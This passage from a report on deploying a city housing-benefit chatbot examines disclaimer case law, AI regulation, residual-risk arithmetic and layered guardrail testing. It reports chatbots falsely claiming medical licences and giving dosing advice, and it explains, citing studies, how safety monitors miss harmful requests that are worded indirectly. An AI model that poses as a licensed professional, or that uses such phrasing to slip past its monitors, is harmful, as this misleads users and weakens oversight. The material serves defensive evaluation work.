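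The first of the judge's three grounds for ruling for OpenAI was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts" (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). The summary of the ruling in Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) indicates that the judge relied on the case record as well as ChatGPT's warnings.

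That record contained much more than a standard disclaimer. According to Loeb & Loeb, ChatGPT had told the journalist that it was not connected to the internet and could not read the document, and it produced the false summary only after repeated attempts. The journalist already knew about the lawsuit, had seen ChatGPT make mistakes before and established within an hour and a half that the summary was wrong. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, also attributes the result to OpenAI's warnings about errors and to "red flags" in the conversation.

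The case therefore does not show that a standing disclaimer would have been enough. OpenAI would also have won without the first ground. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and the judge held that Walters could not.

*Walters* is also a weak precedent for claims about advice. The person who read the false statement did not believe it, and the person who sued had taken no part in the conversation. A resident who signs a settlement on the system's advice is both the person who read the advice and the person harmed by it, and probably asked because they did not know the answer. The case supports the city more if its warning was specific than if it was general, because a reader who is told that the system cannot read a particular document has a clear reason to doubt its summary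 of that document.

### Product liability

A user may also argue that a chatbot is a defective product. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app company, describes the main American ruling on this point. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, alleging that its Character.AI app, which lets people talk with invented characters, had caused the death of her 14-year-old son.

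In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and reporting tools. The company had argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech barred the whole case, but Conway declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

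The parties later settled, and the case ended on 15 October 2026 without a finding on whether the allegations were true. As of 25 October, Moen had found no case in which a court held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

Conway's distinction affects how a resident might frame a claim against the city. A complaint that the assistant had no check to stop it giving legal advice concerns design, and is closer to the defects that Conway allowed Garcia to pursue than a complaint about content, such as that the assistant told the resident to sign. No court has settled whether a free assistant on a council website is a product.

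A disclaimer would help against a third complaint, that the city failed to warn users, but much less against a complaint about the missing check. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of US law that many courts follow, advises that a warning is no substitute for a safer design when the maker could reasonably have adopted one. Output guardrails are cheap and widely available, so a deployer that used only a disclaimer might struggle to explain why it had none.

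### Practising without a licence

Licensing laws create a different problem for disclaimers, because the state may not need to show that anyone relied on the advice. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over characters that posed as doctors. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

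The investigator reported feeling sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When asked whether she could assess the need for medication, she replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". She then said she was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April. These are the state's allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

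Character.AI's defence rests largely on its disclaimers. The company told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026) that every chat has prominent disclaimers explaining that a character is not a real person and that users should treat its words as fiction. Other disclaimers tell users not to rely on characters for professional advice. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) thinks this defence may be hard to sustain against the allegations.

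Two features of the state's case support that view. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone, so the company cannot win simply by showing that users heeded the disclaimers. The state also argues that using the title "psychiatrist" is itself unauthorised practice, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* reports. The company's best reply may be that a character labelled as fiction does not present itself as a doctor. But Emilie claimed a licence when asked directly, so a user would have to weigh that claim against a general notice that everything is fiction.

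Pennsylvania asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the conduct while the case continues. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million, according to WHP 580's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). Bankruptcy pauses most American lawsuits against a company, but many government actions to enforce regulations are exempt, so the state's suit may continue. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked for user protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

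In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, White (2026) reported in June that characters on five other sites had also given false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a journalist prompted them. These were role-playing and companion apps, but ordinary assistants can make a milder form of the same mistake. In the British study of legal advice, ChatGPT used openings such as "As a lawyer". The city can forbid such phrases in its system prompt and search for them in its output check, which would be more useful than a disclaimer contradicting them.

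Private claimants have made similar arguments against OpenAI in the following three suits, all from the second half of 2026. No ruling in any of them has been reported.

| Claimant | Main allegation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida | ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in the lung | CBS News, July |
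| David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington | ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses, and he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it | CBS News, October |
| The parents of a woman with epilepsy | ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive | Law360, October |

Winters argues that ChatGPT went beyond providing information and practised medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI replies that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. Rosenthal's suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, alleges that the advice broke California law and that ChatGPT reassured him when he chose to disregard his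 doctor. The third suit also alleges unlicensed practice of medicine, according to the summary in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

These cases could test whether stating that a system is not a doctor protects a developer when its answers resemble a doctor's instructions. If a court treats a dosing schedule as medical practice regardless of any notice, a disclaimer will do little against this kind of claim. If the court asks whether the system presented itself as a doctor, the wording on the screen will matter much more. ChatGPT is a general assistant, though, and the housing assistant's provider would have a further argument if its system normally refused medical questions.

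### Misleading claims about the system

Marketing can create liability that a disclaimer does not remove. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, imposed a $193,000 penalty on DoNotPay in an order that became final in January 2025. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the company had marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence that it was. The case concerned advertising, not the unauthorised practice of law. If the city promised "expert help with your eviction" on its home page, a disclaimer under the answers would be a poor defence against a similar complaint.

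Florida sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in June 2026, and at least six more states followed on 14 October. Moen found no ruling in any of these suits by 25 October.

Courts may not expect the public to check AI output as they expect lawyers to. Judges in several countries have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations invented by an AI tool, and a database cited by Blanchard and colleagues listed 1,434 cases involving such material by May 2026. Lawyers have a professional duty to check that a tenant does not have, and Rivers thought it reasonable for an airline passenger not to check.

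### Rules on warnings and advice

Legislation can set in advance what legal effect a warning has. Some laws require a warning, others forbid the advice even with a warning, and a proposal in New York would do both.

A notice reading "this is not therapy" would not make a prohibited service lawful. By November 2026, seven American states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). The details differ between states. Illinois' 2025 law forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it communicate with clients in a therapeutic role.

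California's Assembly Bill 489, also from 2025, forbids words in an AI system's advertising or functionality that suggest a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. It does not ban health information from an AI or require a general disclaimer. A chatbot called "Dr. Ana" could break the rule even if its answers were accurate.

New York's Senate Bill 7263, introduced in 2025, deals with disclaimers most directly. As introduced, it would bar owners of chatbots from letting them give substantive advice that would be a crime or unauthorised legal practice if an unlicensed person gave it. Owners would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but this alone would not protect owners from liability. Users who suffered harm could sue. Deployers with users in New York should check whether this bill or a similar one has become law.

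The European Union's AI Act is less restrictive. Article 50 requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The Act's definition of "provider" includes an organisation that has a system built and runs it under its own name, so it could cover the city as well as the developer. The required notice does not have to address whether the advice is sound, and Article 50 does not forbid legal or medical advice.

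| Rule | Requires a warning | Treats a warning as insufficient | Forbids the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois' ban on AI therapy | No | Yes, for therapy | Yes, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy |
| California's Assembly Bill 489 | No | Not stated; it targets the false impression itself | No, only the suggestion that a licensed professional is giving it |
| New York's Senate Bill 7263, as introduced | Yes, that the user is talking to an AI | Yes | Yes, where a person would need a licence |
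| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, that the user is dealing with an AI, unless obvious | No | No |

The same notice can therefore have different legal effects under different laws. "You are talking to an AI" could satisfy Article 50, but under the New York bill it would not protect a city from liability if its assistant told a tenant to accept a settlement. If an assistant has users in several places, the safest course is to show every notice that any of these laws requires and block any advice that one of them forbids.

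## Calculating the risk left when the layers are combined

Whatever a notice does for the city in court, some out-of-scope advice will still reach residents, and some of them will act on it. *Residual risk* is the harm that the city should still expect after all its safeguards have acted. For one month, it is a product of five terms:

residual risk = *N* × *a* × *m* × *u* × *h*

| Term | Meaning | Measured among |
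|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of out-of-scope requests | All messages |
| *a* | Share for which the model writes out-of-scope advice | Out-of-scope requests |
| *m* | Share that the guardrail misses | Requests for which the model wrote such advice |
| *u* | Share of users who act without checking | Users who saw the advice |
| *h* | Average harm | Users who acted without checking |

Each share applies only to cases in which the earlier layers failed, and those cases may be harder than average. A guardrail's overall miss rate is therefore the wrong value for *m*, unless that rate is the same for requests the model answers and requests the model declines.

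Suppose the model writes advice in response to 20% of the city's 2,000 monthly out-of-scope requests, or 400. In a separate test, the guardrail misses 10% of the 2,000 requests. If it also misses 10% of the 400, 40 pieces of advice reach residents. If half of those residents act on the advice without checking it, 20 people are exposed to harm. If one in ten of them loses $5,000 and the others lose nothing, the average loss per person, *h*, is $500 and the residual risk is $10,000 a month. All these figures are illustrative.

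An input guardrail acts before the model, but the order does not affect the result. The city could also start from the 200 requests that the guardrail misses and calculate what share of those the model answers.

### Independence and its limits

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual argument for layering, which is that miss rates multiply when layers fail independently. On that assumption, 40 requests get through (2,000 × 20% × 10%). But the two test results are compatible with any number from 0 to 200. None get through if all 200 of the guardrail's misses are among the 1,600 requests that the model declines. If all 200 are among the 400 that the model answers, *m* is 50% and 200 get through.

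In general, if two layers have overall failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of requests on which both fail lies between

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) and min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

With *k* layers, the lower bound on the probability that they all fail is the sum of their failure rates minus (*k* − 1), or zero if that is negative. The upper bound is the smallest of those failure rates. A third layer therefore improves the worst case only if it fails less often than both of the others.

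Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate between these bounds in terms of the correlation *ρ* between the two layers' failures:

share on which both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

A correlation of zero gives the simple product, and a positive one means the layers tend to fail together. For the city, the formula gives 40 + 240*ρ* requests a month. The table also shows how many residents act unchecked if a warning reduces the share who do so from 50% to 45%.

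| Correlation | Advice reaching residents | Acting unchecked, no warning (50%) | Acting unchecked, with warning (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 (lowest possible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (independent) | 40 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 160 | 80 | 72 |
| 0.67 (highest possible) | 200 | 100 | 90 |

With the warning in place, 90 residents act unchecked in the worst case and 18 if the layers are independent. That is ten fewer than without the warning in the worst case and two fewer under independence. To lower the number as much as moving from the worst case to independence does, the warning would have to cut the rate of unchecked action from 50% to 10%, a far larger cut than any disclaimer has achieved in the experiments on decisions.

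The 45% is also conditional on the advice having got past both layers. Such advice will often concern something close to housing benefit and may link to the city's own pages, so a warning that works on obviously odd answers could be less effective here.

### How often a guardrail misses what the model answers

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured *m* directly, but for harmful requests rather than out-of-scope ones. The paper used 647 requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same aim. Gemma-4-31B, the model under test, answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. The guardrails also flagged the indirect versions least often. The table pools the three versions.

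| Guardrail | Missed, all requests | Missed, requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38% | 89% |
| Qwen3Guard | 24% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 30% | 48% |
| WildGuard | 20% | 48% |

Multiplying the overall rates for Llama Guard 3 gives an estimate of about 160 of the 1,941 versions getting past both the model and the guardrail, but the true number was about 380. The size of the gap depends on the mix of wordings, and was much smaller among the indirect versions alone (85% against 96%).

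Karne's explanation is that the model and the guardrails both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's internal activity between indirect and blunt versions of requests, then added that difference to the guardrail's activity as it processed indirect requests that the model had answered. The guardrail flagged 100% of these requests, up from 26%, although their text had not changed.

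Something similar could happen with legal advice. Both layers can easily recognise "I need legal advice about my eviction" as a legal request, but they may both miss "He'll drop it if I'm out by the 30th. Good deal?" Karne did not test requests like these.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) is closer to the city's subject. It scores guardrails against the rules of legal bodies and, for one comparison, keeps only the requests that the underlying model did not refuse. On the American Bar Association's rules, Amazon's Bedrock guardrail caught about 30% of the violations when given only the request and 32% when also given the answer. For such a guardrail, *m* would be about 70%.

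### How often two guardrails miss the same thing

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards for AI agents, which can run commands as well as write text. Each safeguard checked whether a proposed action, such as deleting a database, should be stopped. One was a set of 174 pattern rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The table shows how often they missed the 560 actions they should have stopped, counting a referral to a human reviewer as a catch.

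| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second language model caught only about half of what the first one missed, although it caught nearly 90% of the actions overall.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

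equivalent layers = ln(share missed by all) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

A stricter count, which treats referrals to a reviewer as misses, found that two language models together were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers and the rules plus one language model were worth 1.9 to 2.1. By the same measure, the city's prompt and guardrail are together worth two layers if 40 requests get through and about 1.2 if 200 do.

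Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with judges from other developers, the pairs were equivalent to about 1.3 layers, about the same as pairs from a single developer.

The result for pattern rules needs more caution. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. On scripts collected by another team, the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Even independent rules can perform poorly, and these missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a field they were not written for. Pattern rules are better suited to commands than to residents' questions.

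### Why failures coincide

Two layers that share no components can still fail on the same requests, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose 400 of the city's 2,000 requests are close to its subject, like the eviction question, and 1,600 are far from it, like the paracetamol question. Suppose also that the layers fail independently within each group.

| Kind of request | Number | Model answers | Guardrail misses | Both fail |
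|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the subject | 1,600 | 160 (10%) | 40 (2.5%) | 4 |
| Close to the subject | 400 | 240 (60%) | 160 (40%) | 96 |
| All | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 200 (10%) | 100 |

The overall rates are the same as before, but 100 requests get through instead of 40. Yang traces this result to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently written programs fail on the same inputs. A city that calculates its risk from the bottom row alone will underestimate it, so it should calculate the risk for each kind of request and add up the results. It can then also use different values of *h* for a lost home and a bad investment.

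Alotaibi and Ahmed found strong signs of the same effect when they attacked a model behind seven safeguards. Even without safeguards, two rounds of attacks succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding the one strong safeguard, which blocked almost everything. With a second model that refused more readily, the same adjustment removed only 34%. Yang's estimates of the part due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method, so no single figure will apply to the city.

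Shared components can add to this. If the city uses the same language model to write answers and to check them, the model may misread "should I sign?" both times. Models from different developers are also trained on much of the same public text, which may be why changing developer helped so little in Yang's tests. An unclear scope policy is another shared cause of errors.

### Reducing the overlap

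Working on the requests that already get past one layer usually reduces the remaining risk with the least effort. On the figures in the table above, halving the guardrail's miss rate on requests close to the subject would stop 48 pieces of out-of-scope advice a month, while catching every request far from the subject would stop four.

Training can help a guardrail catch the harmful requests that the model answers. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on indirect, direct and blunt versions of the same harmful requests, and on matching harmless requests. The guardrail then caught 89% of the harmful requests that the model answered, up from 24%. When Karne instead added harmless requests that sound dangerous, a common way to reduce false alarms, the guardrail learned to discount indirect phrasing. The city could collect the out-of-scope requests that its model answers, write each in several ways and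 include them in the guardrail's training or instructions.

It also helps if the layers use different information, which is another reason to combine an input check with an output check and a search for set phrases.

A safeguard's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it will add to other safeguards. Yang added a set of cloud-service rules to the pattern rules, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count. But when combined with any three of the language-model judges, the extended rules stopped no more actions than the original rules did in the same combination. Almost all the actions that only the extended rules caught were already stopped by every judge.

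### What ablation studies have measured

An *ablation study* adds or removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes. A full study for the city would run the same requests through four arrangements. If the model without its scope prompt answers every request, the results would look like this.

| | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| No scope prompt | 2,000 get through | 200 |
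| With scope prompt | 400 | Between 0 and 200 |

Only the last cell shows the overlap. The available studies of out-of-scope requests fill in parts of this table. Chua and colleagues compared prompting and separate classifiers as alternatives, while Vedadi and colleagues tested a combination in g-AMIE, which used a prompt and a guardrail that could revise each reply up to three times. g-AMIE gave no individualised medical advice in 90% of consultations. Under the same restriction, nurse practitioners and physician assistants achieved this in 91.7% of consultations and primary care physicians in 71.7%. The 90% figure does not show how much the guardrail contributed.

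Fuller ablations exist for related problems. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tested safeguards against attacks on groups of cooperating AI agents, and *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tested an assistant that plans and writes research reports. The last column gives the share of the previous row's failures that the added safeguard let through, which corresponds to *m*.

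| System | Safeguards | Got through | Share of previous failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of agents | None | 27.1% | – |
| | Guard on each agent | 7.8% | 29% |
| | The same, plus checks on message topics | 5.1% | 65% |
| Research assistant | None | 67.6% | – |
| | Input guard | 54.9% | 81% |
| | Input and plan guards | 51.6% | 94% |
| | All guards | 46.3% | 90% |

The later safeguards all helped, but each let through well over half of the remaining failures. Fixed rules on message format, routing and permissions did even less for the group of agents, reducing successful attacks only from 27.1% to 26.4% when used alone. Adding a different kind of check helps only if it covers the failures that occur.

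When a study adds safeguards in a fixed order, a safeguard's measured contribution is also larger if it comes first. If the layers are independent, adding the city's prompt first would stop 1,600 requests, and the guardrail would then stop another 360. In the opposite order, the guardrail would stop 1,800 and the prompt 160. The finding that the research assistant's input guard contributed most may partly reflect its place in the sequence.

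Counting the guardrail's refusals separately from the model's avoids some of this confusion. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe two guarded systems that refused 100 and 91 of the same 100 harmful requests. The guardrail blocked 99 of the requests in the first system and none in the second, where the model declined all 91. An organisation that switched to a more compliant model in the second system would be left without a working guardrail.

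### How false refusals add up

Each layer also turns away some residents with legitimate questions. If two layers each wrongly refuse 1% of the 98,000 in-scope questions and their errors are independent, they turn away

98,000 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1,950 residents.

The total would be 980 if both layers refused the same questions and 1,960 if they never refused the same one. Overlap therefore lowers this total but lets more out-of-scope requests through.

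The number of residents turned away for each piece of advice stopped rises quickly as the city adds layers. If the layers fail independently, adding the guardrail to the prompt stops 360 pieces of advice and turns away about 970 more residents, or roughly three for each piece stopped. Adding another language-model check with the same error rates would stop 36 of the remaining 40 pieces and turn away up to 960 more residents, or up to about 27 for each piece stopped. If the new check's failures overlapped with the existing guardrail's as much as those of Yang's two judges did, it would stop only about 20 pieces and turn away up to 48 residents for each.

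The city should compare adding a new guardrail with the simpler option of making the existing one stricter. Karne did this for 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. The best single guardrail let 153 through. Adding the second guardrail that worked best with it reduced this to 108, but the share of harmless messages flagged rose from 1% to 1.8%. When Karne made the single guardrail strict enough to flag 1.8% as well, it let 116 through, so adding the second guardrail stopped eight more requests than making the first one stricter.

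Even these calculations can be too optimistic, because layers together may refuse requests that each would allow on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards one at a time on the same 100 harmless requests, and 60 were refused at least once. With all seven in place, the system refused 83, including 23 that had passed every safeguard separately. Two of the safeguards changed how the model produced its answer, which probably explains the extra refusals. The model, Vicuna-7B, was old and the requests resembled harmful ones, so the city's figures should be much lower, but it still has to measure false refusals with all its layers in place.

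More layers do not always mean more refusals. In the research assistant, adding the input guard reduced over-refusal from 13.7% to 6.4%.

A refusal also does less harm if it helps the user ask a question the assistant can answer. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university assistant with safeguards before, during and after it writes an answer. Strict guardrails often rejected valid questions that contained words associated with forbidden subjects. The assistant now searches its documents for related material and offers alternative wordings that the user can click. If a resident's question about "my eviction" triggered a refusal, a similar system could offer "When does my benefit stop if I move out?" instead.

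### How one layer can weaken another

The documents that help the model stay accurate can make a guardrail less reliable. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrail models on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. They also changed 8.4% of the verdicts on answers, and 64% of the changes in a hand-checked sample were for the worse. Attaching just one passage was enough to cause most of the problem. Asking the guardrails to reason more or warning them about the extra text helped only slightly.

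The city can avoid this by giving its scope guardrail the resident's question and the model's answer, but not the retrieved pages. If it also wants to check whether the pages support the answer, it should do that in a separate call.

The model's wording can also cause errors in an output check. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that guardrails were more likely to pass harmful answers containing a phrase of refusal. A scope prompt that leads the model to write "I can't give legal advice" could make the output check more likely to pass any advice that follows.

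Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the combined effect of such interactions under deliberate attack. Six safeguards together let through 57% of harmful requests, more than the 47% implied by their separate results. The strongest safeguard alone did worse, letting through 65%.

Safeguards may also make users trust an assistant more. Some users in the disclaimer experiments thought that a disclaimer made an assistant seem more professional. A visible message such as "This answer has passed our safety checks" might have a stronger effect, but the studies described here did not test this. The formula shows when such an effect would outweigh a safeguard's benefit. If half of residents normally act on advice without checking it, 400 pieces of advice lead to 200 unchecked actions. A guardrail that lets only 40 pieces through leads to 40 at most, even if every resident who receives one acts unchecked. A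 disclaimer blocks no advice, so it does net harm if it raises the share who act unchecked from 50% to 55%.

Staff may relax one layer because another exists. A team that trusts its guardrail might shorten the scope prompt or switch to a cheaper model. If the model then answered 40% of out-of-scope requests instead of 20%, and the layers failed independently, the number getting through would double from 40 to 80, while the guardrail's own test results stayed the same. None of these studies measured how often this happens. The city can limit the risk by setting a separate target for each layer, for example that the model must answer no more than 20% of out-of-scope requests with the guardrail switched off.

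## Testing the whole system and monitoring it in use

The city cannot know its residual risk until it measures failure rates on its own system. It can measure some before launch by sending the assistant prepared messages and asking volunteers to use it. Other failures will show up only in real conversations, so testing has to continue after release.

### Building the test set

A test set is a list of messages, each with a note of what a correct reply must include and what it must leave out. A test set for the housing assistant might have six groups of messages.

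| Group | Tests | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions within scope | 600 | "When will my first payment arrive?" | Answer |
| In-scope questions that sound out of scope | 300 | "I've had an eviction notice. Do you keep paying until I leave?" | Answer |
| Far from the subject | 300 | The paracetamol question | Refuse with a referral |
| Close to the subject | 600 | The eviction settlement question | Benefit rules, no view on signing, and a referral |
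| Conversations that drift out of scope | 300 | Four messages about a landlord's offer, ending in "So what would you do?" | The same |
| Emergencies | 300 | A child's overdose, mentioned in a question about an interview | Emergency number first |

The in-scope questions about evictions are there to expose false refusals that questions about payment dates would not reveal.

Test messages should come from real people where possible, for example from call-centre records with personal details removed. Residents misspell words, leave out facts and put several questions in one message, which staff rarely do when they write test messages. Even the best guardrail in the JPMorgan test caught only about half of the real off-topic messages.

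Conversations are harder to prepare because a scripted third message may make no sense after the assistant's actual second reply. A tester can play the resident instead, following a short description of the situation. For other languages, fluent speakers should write some messages from scratch, since translated English questions tend to keep English phrasing.

The city should also set aside about half of the test set and use it only before a release. If developers keep adjusting the prompt until a known question gets the right answer, that question no longer shows how the assistant handles new ones. The GOV.UK Chat team similarly rules out fixes aimed at specific queries, because an improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat*.

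### Running the layers separately and together

The city can measure each layer by having the checks record their results without blocking anything. The input check scores the message, the model answers it regardless, and the output check evaluates the answer. This run shows which requests each layer would have caught and which would have got past them all. A second run without the scope prompt shows how much the prompt contributes.

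These runs miss how layers affect each other, such as when a flagged message adds a reminder to the model's instructions. The last run therefore needs every layer switched on, and testers should use the same web page or app that residents will use. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) points out that even the same version of a model can come with different instructions, tools and safeguards depending on how people reach it. The study put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 through ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and the interface that programmers use, asking each question three times in each.

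Repeating each test matters because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If the assistant recommends signing in one of every five replies to the eviction question, a single test has a 20% chance of revealing it, and three tests have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³).

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the assistant passes every one of 300 tests. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

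(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, a system with no failures in 300 tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%. At that upper limit, it would give advice in response to about 20 of the city's 2,000 out-of-scope requests each month. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the city would need 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%, and five raise it to about 3.5%.

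The rule applies separately to each kind of request and each language. If only 30 of the 300 tests concern eviction agreements, the failure rate on those requests could still be as high as about 10%, even if the assistant passes every test. Similarly, 100 tests in Polish without a failure support an upper limit of 3% for Polish speakers, however many tests the city ran in English. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions also provide less evidence than 300 different questions, because the assistant will tend to get all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong.

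### Checking the automatic grader

Grading 2,400 test replies three times would take staff weeks, so most teams use a language model instead. The city has to compare the model's grades with human grades before relying on them.

The share of answers on which the two agree can be misleading when failures are rare. If human reviewers find out-of-scope advice in 20 of 500 answers, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 96% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

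κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The useless grader scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For grades on a scale, *weighted kappa* penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Reis and colleagues used quadratic weights for their five-point scale of disclaimers and referrals, so confusing levels 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as confusing neighbouring levels.

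The team tried five language models as graders. Two doctors independently graded 240 of the 908 answers, 60 from each model under test, using the same instructions as the graders. GPT-4o's grades matched the doctors' grades best overall.

| Model that wrote the answers | Agreement between the two doctors | Agreement of GPT-4o with the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.756 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.583 | 0.602 |
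| Grok 3 | 0.714 | 0.415 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.756 | 0.707 |

The doctors' agreement with each other is a benchmark for the grader. On Claude's answers, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed among themselves. On Grok's answers it did much worse, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.527 on the same answers. A city that validated its grader on one model's answers and then switched models could lose grading accuracy without noticing. The figures may also slightly overstate GPT-4o's performance, because the researchers chose it using the same 240 answers. It is safer to choose a grader on one half of the sample and measure its performance on the other.

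For the housing assistant, two staff members could each grade several hundred answers, including plenty that the team knows to be bad. This gives the grader's recall on bad answers and its false-alarm rate on good ones, from which the city can correct its results:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the grader catches 90% of bad answers, wrongly flags 2% of good ones and flags 3% of the test replies overall. The true failure rate is then about 1.1%, and about two-thirds of the flagged replies are fine. The rule of three is also weaker when the grader misses failures. In their tests of mixed requests, Liu and colleagues used a judge that missed about 30% of errors. If that judge found no failures in 300 tests, the upper limit on the true failure rate would be about 1.4%, rather than 1%.

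### Why tests need real users

Tests with prepared messages measure how the assistant responds to questions worded by someone other than the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

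The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the health service's website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios as though they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that led to that choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

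For comparison, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models. They also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as people who had a model, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

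People did not benefit fully from the models' knowledge, for two reasons. First, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, often because people had not described all their symptoms. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, people had trouble identifying the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The share was only slightly higher, at 39%, among the conditions people finally named.

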